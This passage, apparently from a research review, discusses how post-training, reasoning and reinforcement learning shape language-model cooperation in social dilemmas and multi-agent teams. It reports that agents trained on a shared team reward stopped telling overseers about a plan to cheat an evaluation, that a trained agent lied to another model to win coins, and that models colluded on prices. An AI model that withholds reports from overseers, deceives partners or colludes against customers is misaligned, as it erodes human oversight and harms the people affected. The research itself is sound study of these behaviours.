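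SmolLM2 looks even less like a cooperator. Its base model cooperates at least 99% of the time in all five games in the first table, but in the traveler's dilemma it picks amounts only 4% of the way up from the lowest allowed. It may simply tend to pick the first option on the list. In an earlier paper by much the same team, the cooperative action in the public goods game was labeled A0 and the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma was labeled A3. If CoopShift kept that order, a model that always picked the first option would look generous in the public goods game and selfish in the traveler's dilemma. Base DeepSeekMath and base Llama 3.1 also behave oddly in the common-pool game. They show restraint over 90% of the time when the temptation to take more is lowest or highest, but only about 75 to 84% of the time at the two levels in between, with no obvious economic reason.

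These three families account for much of the headline result. Without them, average contributions in the public goods game rise with training, from 28% for base models to 38% after SFT and 47% at the aligned stage. Donations still fall, from 23% to 16% to 13%. So CoopShift is decent evidence against the claim that RLHF generally makes models cooperative, but it is much weaker evidence that post-training destroys a cooperative disposition, which some of these base models may never have had.

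Other models do respond to the game. As the penalty for volunteering grows, base OLMo-3's volunteering rate falls from 83% to 30%, and base Qwen3's falls from 98% to 82%.

### The memory curse

CoopShift's main finding concerns how seeing more of the past affects agents. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had already found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer record often reduces cooperation. They tested seven released models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, in four games. Each model played against copies of itself for up to 500 rounds, and the agents saw between 0 and 80 past rounds.

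With no history of earlier rounds, most models cooperated very little in the public goods and trust games. A short history usually raised cooperation a lot, because an agent could reward a partner for cooperating. Longer histories then reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw eighty. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

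When agents see the last eighty rounds of a game instead of the last two, a single defection stays in the record for eighty rounds instead of two. If the partner responds by defecting, that defection is recorded too, giving each agent more reason to distrust the other. To check that the content of the record, rather than its length, had reduced cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept eighty rounds in the prompt of a trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way.

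They also paired agents that saw a record of two rounds with agents that saw a record of eighty. In the trust game, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 28 percentage points more often with the short record than with the long one. Because both agents were in the same game, this makes it less likely that cooperation was lower with long records only because those games happened to start badly.

In the agents' written reasoning, words about trust and sustaining cooperation also became rarer, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning about long-term benefits, taken from public goods games. With eighty rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in the public goods game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which wasn't part of the fine-tuning. They interpret this as evidence that thinking ahead protects against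 the curse. That may be right, but 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model could also have learned simply to cooperate.

The models usually sustained cooperation better when they answered without written reasoning. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it. Liu and colleagues picked the game with the largest effect for each model, so this gap isn't typical. An agent that reasons in writing often lists its partner's past defections, which makes another defection easier to justify.

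### How much of the curse comes from post-training

All seven models in that paper were finished products, so it couldn't show when the problem appears. CoopShift can, and uses two simple measures. Let *p*(*L*) be a checkpoint's cooperation rate, averaged over the six two-choice games, when it sees *L* past rounds. The history change is

*H* = *p*(40) − *p*(2)

and a negative value means that a longer record lowers cooperation. The stage difference *K* is one stage's *H* minus another's. For OLMo-3, *H* is +1.7 percentage points for the base model and −13.5 after SFT. So *K* is −13.5 − 1.7 = −15.2, meaning that the longer record costs the SFT model 15.2 points more cooperation than it costs the base model.

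| Average over seven families | History change *H* | Families with a decline |
|---|---|---|
| **Base** | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| **SFT** | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| **Aligned** | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

Most of the added decline appears with SFT, which accounts for 6.9 of the 9.8 points between base and aligned models. The step from SFT to aligned adds another 2.8 points, which could easily be chance with only seven families. The 95% interval for the SFT effect, estimated from the spread between families, runs from about −13.7 to −0.2 points and only just excludes zero. InternLM2 went the other way, with a decline of 7.6 points in the base model and 2.3 after SFT. In OLMo-3, preference tuning reduced the decline from 13.5 points to 8.9.

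A base model that always picks the same option can't change its choices with history, so the three families near 100% could produce this result artificially too. But this result holds up better than the one about cooperation rates. Without those families, the average changes are −2.7 points for base models, −7.3 after SFT and −9.0 for aligned models.

SFT only shows a model examples of good answers, but it may have this effect because it teaches models to use what is in the prompt. A base model that mostly ignores the record can't retaliate against anything in it. After SFT, the model is better at following the instruction to collect points and at taking the other players' past moves into account, and two agents that both do this can reason their way into repeated mutual defection. This is a guess, but it fits the stronger response to payoffs after post-training. If it's right, the memory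 curse is partly a side effect of models becoming more competent at the task, and developers can't fix it just by changing how people rate answers.

### Kind in one round, less so in two hundred

The comparison between SFT and aligned models shows the effect of preference tuning most directly. In a one-shot public goods game, with no record and no mention of future rounds, aligned models contributed 8.6 percentage points more than SFT models. In repeated play with forty rounds visible, they contributed 0.8 points less. In the volunteer's dilemma, aligned models went from 2.7 points above SFT models in one-shot play to 7.3 points below in repeated play, and the difference shifted in that direction in all seven model families.

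This is roughly what we should expect from training on single answers. Raters may well like a generous first move, and a one-shot game measures little else. However, the gap between aligned and SFT models varies a lot across model families. In repeated public goods play, it has a standard deviation of 20 points, mostly because Zephyr became much more generous and DeepSeekMath much less. In the donation game, aligned models were slightly less cooperative even in one round, and in the trust game they compared better with SFT models when play was repeated.

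Because players in self-play create their own history, Liu and colleagues also tested SFT and aligned models using identical records from earlier public goods games. They varied whether the models saw the record and whether the prompt said that the current round was the last or that the game was very likely to continue.

| Effect of showing the record | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Another round is likely** | −16 points | −22 points |
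| **This is the last round** | −16 points | −12 points |

In the last round, keeping the money earns more whatever the others did before. The record still lowered contributions in that round, so part of the response isn't strategic. Preference-tuned models that simply aimed to please would hardly need a record to decide whether to contribute then. But the difference between the two stages is uncertain here because results varied widely between model families.

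Training after RLHF can raise cooperation again. Liu and colleagues tested four later checkpoints of Nemotron-Cascade, the first of which had further reinforcement learning on following instructions. With forty rounds visible, average cooperation across five games was 46% for the base model, 45% after SFT, 39% after RLHF and 53% after the instruction training. At that stage, seeing a longer history still reduced cooperation by 11 points, a larger drop than the base model's.

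### Which models predict what people do

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well base and aligned models predict people's choices. They tested 120 pairs of base and aligned models from 23 families on 10,050 human decisions from bargaining, price negotiation, a persuasion game between a seller and a buyer, and two repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. At each decision, they gave the model everything that had happened so far and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. They then measured the correlation between these probabilities and what people had done.

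Base models won 213 comparisons and aligned models won 22, a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. Aligned models normally receive prompts in a chat format and base models in plain text. When both received the same format, whether chat or plain text, base models still won by about 5 to 1.

The result reversed when there was no history. Aligned models won by 4.1 to 1 on one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 on choices between lotteries. The same reversal occurred within bargaining games, where aligned models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

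Shapira and colleagues call this a normative bias. They argue that raters reward cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so aligned models predict that people will behave as they should. In a long game, people also bluff and retaliate. Training under the RLHF formula could nearly remove such behaviour from a model's predictions. The best model under that formula multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a base model thinks a player is equally likely to forgive or retaliate, and the reward is 1 for forgiving and 0 for retaliating. The predicted probability of forgiveness rises from 50% to 88% with *β* at 0.5, and to 98% with *β* at 0.25.

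The term "normative" here covers both what raters approve of and what game theory recommends. Shapira and colleagues support their account by showing that in one-shot games, aligned models' predictions are closer to the Nash equilibrium than base models' are. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma the equilibrium is to defect, which raters would be unlikely to call fair. Aligned models may instead have become better at giving the textbook answer, which people in one-shot games follow reasonably well. The aligned models had also been through both SFT and preference tuning, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two made the difference.

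These results are compatible with CoopShift, where aligned models react more strongly to a long history, because predicting a person's move and choosing one's own are different tasks. A model can respond strongly to a record of defections and still respond differently from a person. A model that predicts human play well is also not necessarily a good partner, since people cooperate imperfectly themselves.

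Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar pattern in experiments far beyond games. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. They compared Qwen, Llama and OLMo models by the probability each assigned to people's responses. In almost every direct comparison, the base model assigned them a higher probability than its post-trained version did.

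The average differences between base and post-trained models were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they are growing. Within the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the newer base models were better at predicting people. Overconfidence can't fully explain the gap, because post-trained models were also less accurate at predicting people's most likely response.

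Binz and colleagues found the effect in every area of psychology they tested, whereas Shapira and colleagues found that aligned models did better on simple one-shot choices. Differences in scoring may explain some of this disagreement. The measure used by Binz and colleagues penalises overconfidence heavily, while a correlation doesn't penalise it as long as the model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices.

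Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores to the prompt made almost no difference to how well a model predicted that person's answers. This is one more reason not to treat an agent given a personality description as a stand-in for a real person with that personality. Whether post-training makes models less human-like depends on what the training aims for. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on earlier human data of the same kind, predicted people better than the model it started from, even on new tasks.

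### What a comparison of checkpoints can isolate

Checkpoints from one family share the same size, architecture and pretraining data, so a difference between them comes from post-training. This is a big advantage over comparing finished models from different companies, but this comparison doesn't show which part of post-training caused the difference. The seven families in CoopShift used different example answers and rewards, and nobody has yet varied the SFT data one part at a time to see which examples make a model less patient with its partners.

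Self-play complicates the comparison further, because replacing a base model with its SFT version also changes its partners. Base models also have to write a rationale and pick a label, a format that only the later stages trained for. Shuffling the options would be an easy way to test how much of the base models' apparent cooperation depends on the order in which the options are listed.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns model size. The CoopShift models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, while the models that companies sell as agents are generally much larger, have had far more reinforcement learning and rarely come with a public base version. Shapira and colleagues included models of 70 billion parameters and found that the base models' advantage grew with size, but they measured how well the models predicted people's choices, not how the models themselves played. So RLHF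 may well have made some of the large commercial models more cooperative, even if it didn't do so consistently in small open ones. A cooperative base model is also not necessarily peaceful. In the war simulations by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4-Base, which had no preference tuning, was especially prone to severe violence.

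## Differences between developers' models and the effect of reinforcement learning

Without public base versions of the large commercial models, researchers can compare the finished models, or take a model and train it further themselves.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

In April 2026, Affonso published the broadest comparison of finished models, covering 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and almost 827,000 decisions. Most games last ten rounds, and the prompt gives the number of rounds and the full history. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials per pairing. The other nine, the most capable, played only against the fixed strategies, with one trial each.

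Averaged over ten games, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The human rate in one-round games is about 37%, near the middle of that range. The ten games included four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games, as well as one that isn't really a social dilemma, in which players want to visit a bar only if it isn't crowded. The models were much more alike when they only had to coordinate, succeeding between 62 and 85% of the time.

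| | Cooperation rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The last two columns are more informative than the first. Claude Opus 4.6 plays close to tit-for-tat, so its high average doesn't come from giving in to defectors. GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its partner does. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates slightly more after a defection, which would reward a partner for defecting.

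The models also differed in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in round nine to zero in round ten. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for the Claude models and a means to more points for Gemini, but adds that the Claude models may just not apply backward induction.

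The evidence that cooperation doesn't predict bargaining demands is a little weaker than it looks. The demands of 32 to 51% come from games between models. Only the 16 mostly cheaper models played these games, and none of them cooperated more than 57% of the time. The Claude models demanded 32 to 41%. Two players who each demand 41% leave 18% of the money unclaimed, so a low demand isn't always good for the pair.

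### Is the developer the cause?

Affonso concludes that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation. The table cited as evidence lists only averages and ranges for each developer. In a calculation from the published rates for the 25 models, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance, but assigning the seven developers' names at random would account for about 25% on average. Splitting the models into the nine most capable and the other 16 accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% for a random split.

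That split also partly reflects differences in the partners each group faced. In the round before each choice, Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated 72% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's 50%. The rates in the table imply that if Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, the gap between the two models would shrink from about 31 points to 17. This correction is rough, since a partner's behaviour depends partly on how the model treats it. The gap between Opus and GPT-5 Nano is real, though, because Nano almost never cooperates, even after its partner has.

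Even a well-established difference between developers couldn't be attributed to RLHF alone, because developers also differ in their pretraining data, example answers, safety training and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Anthropic also uses constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Affonso thinks this may explain why the Claude models reason so similarly, but acknowledges that the data can't show it. In the stage-by-stage comparisons, most of the change came with SFT, which is another reason to be cautious about crediting RLHF.

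Cooperation rates also vary widely among models from the same developer. OpenAI's range from 1.5% to 53.7%. Its small models became less cooperative over time, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over three generations. A company that upgrades its agent to the same developer's next model could therefore get one that cooperates much more or much less.

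### Reasoning models as free-riders

Reasoning may be what changed between generations of models. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, and its developer usually trains it to do this with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that such models often stopped contributing in a public goods game.

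Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first chose between a sanctioning group, whose members could reward and punish each other, and a group without sanctions. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pot. The program multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven agents were in the same group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3.

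| | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or less | Chose the sanctioning group | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
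| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

The five reasoning models, in the bottom rows, all contributed less than the other four models. People averaged 18.3 tokens in the experiment that this one replicates. Contributions in o1-mini's groups fell to zero over time. o1-mini gave openly self-interested reasons, for example that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff where nobody could punish it.

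However, the results don't show that more reasoning means less cooperation. All five reasoning rows are for OpenAI models, and three of them are for o3-mini with different amounts of reasoning. Its contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 to 12.6, although the high-effort figure and o1-preview's each come from a single run.

At high reasoning effort, o3-mini's contributions alone would have earned each agent about 47.5 tokens a round, but sanctions destroyed more than 10 of those, leaving 37.0. GPT-4o contributed only moderately but earned the most of any model because it almost never punished. Rewards outnumber punishments in all nine rows, whereas people punished 1.66 times for every reward.

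The game also doesn't show that being able to punish made any agent cooperate, because the agents chose their own group and the more cooperative models mostly chose the one with sanctions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that adding a punishment stage to a four-player public goods game didn't raise contributions at any model size tested. The agents punished the wrong players, and the models that did this most began in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to retaliate for.

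Llama-3.3-70B contributed the most in this game, but was among the least cooperative models in Affonso's comparison. A model's rank evidently depends heavily on the games and prompts.

### Newer reasoning models

Other early results agreed with the free-riding study. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that o1 cooperated less than GPT-4o and also punished defectors less. Later models fit this pattern less well. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against two scripted partners. One was generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. The other was extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the model cooperating while making sure it never earned less than the model did.

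The three models cooperated 91% of the time with the generous partner and 18% with the extortionate one. The extortionate strategy is built so that the other player earns more by cooperating, although the extortioner gains even more. The models therefore resisted exploitation by punishing the partner, and earned fewer points than they could have.

With generous partners, Claude always cooperated in the last round, and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the prompt had described the partner as cooperative. That differs from Affonso's finding that Gemini 3 Pro always defects at the end, perhaps because Affonso's games gave no information about a partner's reputation.

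de Melo and colleagues also gave the models a game in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated in only about 60% of rounds, sometimes explaining that they were matching a competitive partner. The newer models always cooperated. They still did better than the older ones when the researchers reduced how much they could reason, so some of the improvement probably comes from training. The newer models also differ in size, data, RLHF and safety training, as de Melo and colleagues point out, so the comparison can't isolate reasoning.

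Running the same model with and without reasoning is a better test of how reasoning affects cooperation. In Affonso's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. Liu and colleagues found a large effect in one case, where Gemma-3-12B played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no record of earlier rounds. It earned 200 points when it answered directly and 100 when it reasoned first. When it could see at least one past round, it earned 200 either way.

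Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably make models selfish. It may help a model reach the selfish answer when nothing in the prompt gives a reason to cooperate, and help it reciprocate when the prompt includes a history of earlier moves. The early free-riding may have resulted more from how OpenAI trained its first reasoning models than from reasoning in general, but nobody outside the company can check that.

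### What ordinary reinforcement learning does in a social dilemma

Researchers can directly test how reinforcement learning affects cooperation by training a model on the games themselves. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against a copy of itself, and each player's reward was its own points.

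The training method, GRPO, runs several games from the same starting conditions. It gives each move an advantage, which is how many more points the player earned from that round onward than the average player in the other games. It then makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely.

In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, which had neutral labels and no name, all the models began with some cooperation and drifted toward constant defection, even though nobody told them to be selfish. Each player treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, and defecting against a fixed partner always earns more in the current round. Both copies learn to defect, so both earn less than if they had cooperated.

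An obvious remedy is to reward each player for the points that both earn. Piche and colleagues tried this in Trust-and-Split, a game about dividing coins. In each round, the coins are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other, depending on a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to keep. Their combined score is highest when both are honest and the coins go to the player who values them more. Pairs trained with the shared reward learned to do this and earned nearly the maximum. But when one of these agents played against a greedy agent, it earned 17.5 points per round and the greedy agent earned 50.6.

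Rewarding a whole team can have side effects outside the task too. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents that all receive the same reward. Its cooperation in separate collective-action games didn't improve uniformly and depended on incentives and enforcement. No agent, at any point in training, joined a simulated plan to cheat on an evaluation through a cyberattack. But the share of runs in which an agent reported the plan to the people in charge fell from 77% early in training to 3% or less later. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded agents for reporting to anyone outside the team.

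### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment, which some of Piche's co-authors had earlier helped to develop for small neural networks, changes how much weight training gives to each move. Let *A*ₜ be the agent's own advantage in round *t* and *B*ₜ its partner's. Ordinary training weights the agent's move by *A*ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

*A*ₜ + *βγB*ₜ × (*γA*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …)

The part in brackets summarises how well the agent has done recently, and *γ* reduces the influence of older rounds. *β* sets the strength of the added term. When *β* is zero, the method is ordinary training.

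Suppose *β* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was 2, the bracketed term is 1.8 and the weight is −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 1.8 = 1.43, so training makes cooperation more likely even though it is worse for the agent in the current round. If the earlier advantage was −2, the weight is −3.43 and training discourages cooperation. The agent thus learns to help a partner when earlier rounds have gone well for it and to withhold help when they haven't. A partner that is also learning can then increase its own reward by treating the agent well.

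Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way eight times in each game. In about half the training games the opponent was an earlier version of the agent, so that it didn't learn to handle only its latest self. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agent cooperated with copies of itself and with constant cooperators. Against constant defectors it lost the first round and then defected. In Trust-and-Split, the average points per round were:

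| | Against a cooperator | Against a greedy agent | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator (joint reward)** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 49.9 |
| **Greedy agent (ordinary training)** | 50.6 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

The trained agent gives up very little to the greedy agent, which earns only 30.0 against it. A partner does better by cooperating, but the trained agent isn't entirely fair, since the cooperator still gets only 37.1. In a similar game without messages, the trained agent scored 134 points against an unconditional cooperator, which scored 103.

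Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, a trained Qwen-2.5-7B learned to cheat. For example, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and the much larger model accepted the claim. Against the Advantage Alignment agent, the new agents learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more.

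The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split produced greedy agents, and all three runs with Olmo3 7B broke down into malformed text, although the researchers hadn't adjusted the settings for that model. Training also requires information about how well the partner is doing, which is easy to get when one developer trains both agents but harder when the partner belongs to a competitor. The agent doesn't need this information after training.

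### Fine-tuning on rational and moral preferences

A cheaper approach is to write down the preferences an agent should have, calculate the best choices under those preferences and fine-tune a model on them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-4o, using only 400 examples for each of two agents. The rational agent maximises its own expected payoff. The moral agent maximises an equal mix of that payoff and the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy, an idea that goes back to Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted this way.

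All the examples came from a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The table gives cooperation rates averaged over six sets of payoffs.

| | Moving first | After the other cooperates | After the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| **GPT-4o before fine-tuning** | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| **Rational agent** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
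| **Moral agent** | 98% | 89% | 6% |

GPT-4o already reciprocated almost perfectly, so the moral agent behaves much like the original, except that it responds to the payoffs. In one of the six payoff sets, mutual cooperation gives each player 45 points, while one-sided defection gives the defector 90 and the cooperator 10. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each would average 50. The moral agent returned cooperation 32% of the time in this set and 100% of the time in the other five, while GPT-4o did so at least 90% of the time in all six. Prompting GPT-4o to be rational or moral left cooperation high and didn't make it respond to the payoffs in this way.

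Lu and colleagues call the agents' behaviour largely consistent with the intended preferences, but that description fits the rational agent less well. It always cooperated when moving first, although it would have earned more by defecting, given its own estimate of the other player. In a trust game, it returned money 55% of the time, even though keeping it paid more. In the least equal version of an ultimatum game, it rejected 15 points every time and got 10 instead. The rational agent had therefore learned to defect as second mover in the training game, but had not learned to be self-interested in general. By contrast, o3-mini and o4-mini were almost perfectly selfish in all three games without this fine-tuning.

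The researchers also had the agents set prices for two competing sellers, where cooperation between the agents harms customers. With a prompt that encouraged collusion, GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the rational agent charged less and the moral agent charged the least. With a prompt that stressed competition, the moral agent charged less than the competitive price. GPT-4o's cooperativeness would therefore harm buyers in such a market, and would presumably concern regulators.

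### Cooperation that is hard to exploit

An agent that is hard to exploit cooperates with partners who cooperate and stops cooperating with those who don't. Personality steering mostly fails to produce this behavior because it changes how the agent treats everyone. Ong's agreeableness vector and, in GPT-4o, Sakai's agreeableness prompt both increased cooperation even with partners who always defected. GPT-5 with its own personality scores was a partial exception, but it was already selective without them. Training on joint rewards has the same weakness as personality steering.

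Advantage Alignment has the best evidence of the methods here because only its agents faced opponents trained to exploit them. The moral fine-tuning gave the right pattern, but Lu and colleagues tested it only in single rounds of that dilemma and started from a model that already had the pattern.

For simple games, a prompt may be enough if it describes a rule instead of a trait. Piche and colleagues told an untrained Qwen-2.5-7B to play tit-for-tat, and it more or less did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Similar prompts didn't produce robust cooperation in the two games about dividing items, where an agent has to work out whether its partner's proposal or message counts as a defection.

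Some finished models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reciprocate well without any of this. But a partner who knows that Claude cooperates to the end can safely defect in the last round. A low cooperation rate doesn't protect a model from exploitation either. In Trust-and-Split, an agent trained against GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model in Affonso's comparison, learned to win coins from it with the same lie about scissors and rock. However, Piche and colleagues could afford only one such run.

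## Personality settings in teams that work and bargain

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' moves directly determine the outcome. When agents write software together or negotiate a price, personality first changes their messages to each other, and a rude message doesn't necessarily lead to worse code. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) tested how much this change in messages affects the team's results. They gave every agent in a team the same personality and compared the results on coding, research and bargaining.

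### The prompts and the tasks

The prompts combined seven pairs of opposite adjectives for each trait, such as unkind and kind, with nine levels of intensity. The main experiments used two levels of agreeableness, low and high. The low prompt described the agent as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", and also very distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. The high prompt used the opposite adjectives. The baseline had no personality prompt.

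Words such as "harsh" and "cold" suggest hostility as well as disagreeableness. Keluskar and colleagues therefore added a neutral version: "You are direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus, and prefer efficiency over diplomacy."

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1, all since replaced, on tasks from MultiAgentBench, a public benchmark. In the coding tasks, three agents planned and wrote a small game in a shared file. In the research tasks, five agents discussed the introduction to a paper and tried to develop a new research idea from it. For both, a language model judged how many milestones the team had reached. In the bargaining tasks, a buyer and a seller made offers for a consumer product until one accepted or the talks ended. The researchers measured the share of these negotiations that ended in a deal.

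### Exploring and accepting

To measure how the teams communicated, GPT-4o-mini split each message into segments and labelled them as questions (*Q*), disagreements (*D*), suggestions (*S*) or acknowledgments (*A*), which accept another agent's contribution. A segment could have more than one label. The measure is the share of labels that explore rather than accept:

*φ* = (*Q* + *D* + *S*) / (*Q* + *D* + *S* + *A*)

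"I disagree with that approach. Let's try sorting first" counts as one disagreement and one suggestion. In GPT-4o's baseline coding teams, about 15% of labels were questions, 29% were suggestions, 56% were acknowledgments and almost none were disagreements, so *φ* was 0.44. With low agreeableness, about 10% were questions, 39% were suggestions, 7% were acknowledgments and 45% were disagreements, which raised *φ* to 0.93. *φ* made the same jump for Grok-3, and rose from 0.77 to 0.93 for Claude and from 0.68 to 0.95 for DeepSeek.

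A high *φ* can occur without conflict. DeepSeek's disagreeable agents mostly made suggestions, and only 10% of their labels were disagreements. Prompting DeepSeek's agents to be very agreeable also raised *φ*, to 0.80. Agents can also disagree without hostility. GPT-4o's disagreeable coding agents used no hostile language, while 43% of Claude's segments contained some.

### Why code may protect the result

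The table gives the average number of milestones for each model and prompt.

| | Coding: baseline | Low agreeableness | Neutral wording | Research: baseline | Low agreeableness | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| **Grok-3** | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |

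With low agreeableness, GPT-4o agents reached two thirds fewer research milestones but only 14% fewer coding milestones. Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference to what the team produces. Code has to follow the rules of the programming language and meet the task's specifications, whatever the agents think of each other. The agents write it through fixed actions on a shared file, so a contribution can end up in the program even if no teammate acknowledges it. A research idea exists only in the discussion, so the team never settles on one if nobody accepts anyone else's proposals.

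The messages between Claude's agents make this plausible. One agent called its teammate an incompetent fool, but the same message gave the teammate a usable instruction, which was to fix the game's lack of multiplayer features.

But the contrast between coding and research depends heavily on GPT-4o. Claude lost no milestones in either task. Grok-3's losses were not very different, at 23% in coding and 30% in research, and its coding loss was statistically significant. DeepSeek lost 27% in coding and 40% in research, although its coding loss would be 18% under a different baseline given elsewhere in the paper.

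The coding results are also too imprecise to rule out substantial harm from low agreeableness. For GPT-4o, the 95% interval runs from a small improvement to a loss of 1.46 standard deviations, slightly more than the 1.41 it lost in research. The code quality ratings add little evidence, because GPT-4o's code already received the lowest possible score in every rated baseline run and couldn't score any worse.

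Keluskar and colleagues call agreeableness the only Big Five trait that significantly changes how teams communicate, but they compared it with only two others, conscientiousness and openness, and only in coding. Neither caused the same sharp rise in disagreement. However, low openness cut DeepSeek's coding milestones to 5.7, further than low agreeableness did, so agreeableness doesn't clearly stand out in its effect on the work.

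### What the neutral wording separates

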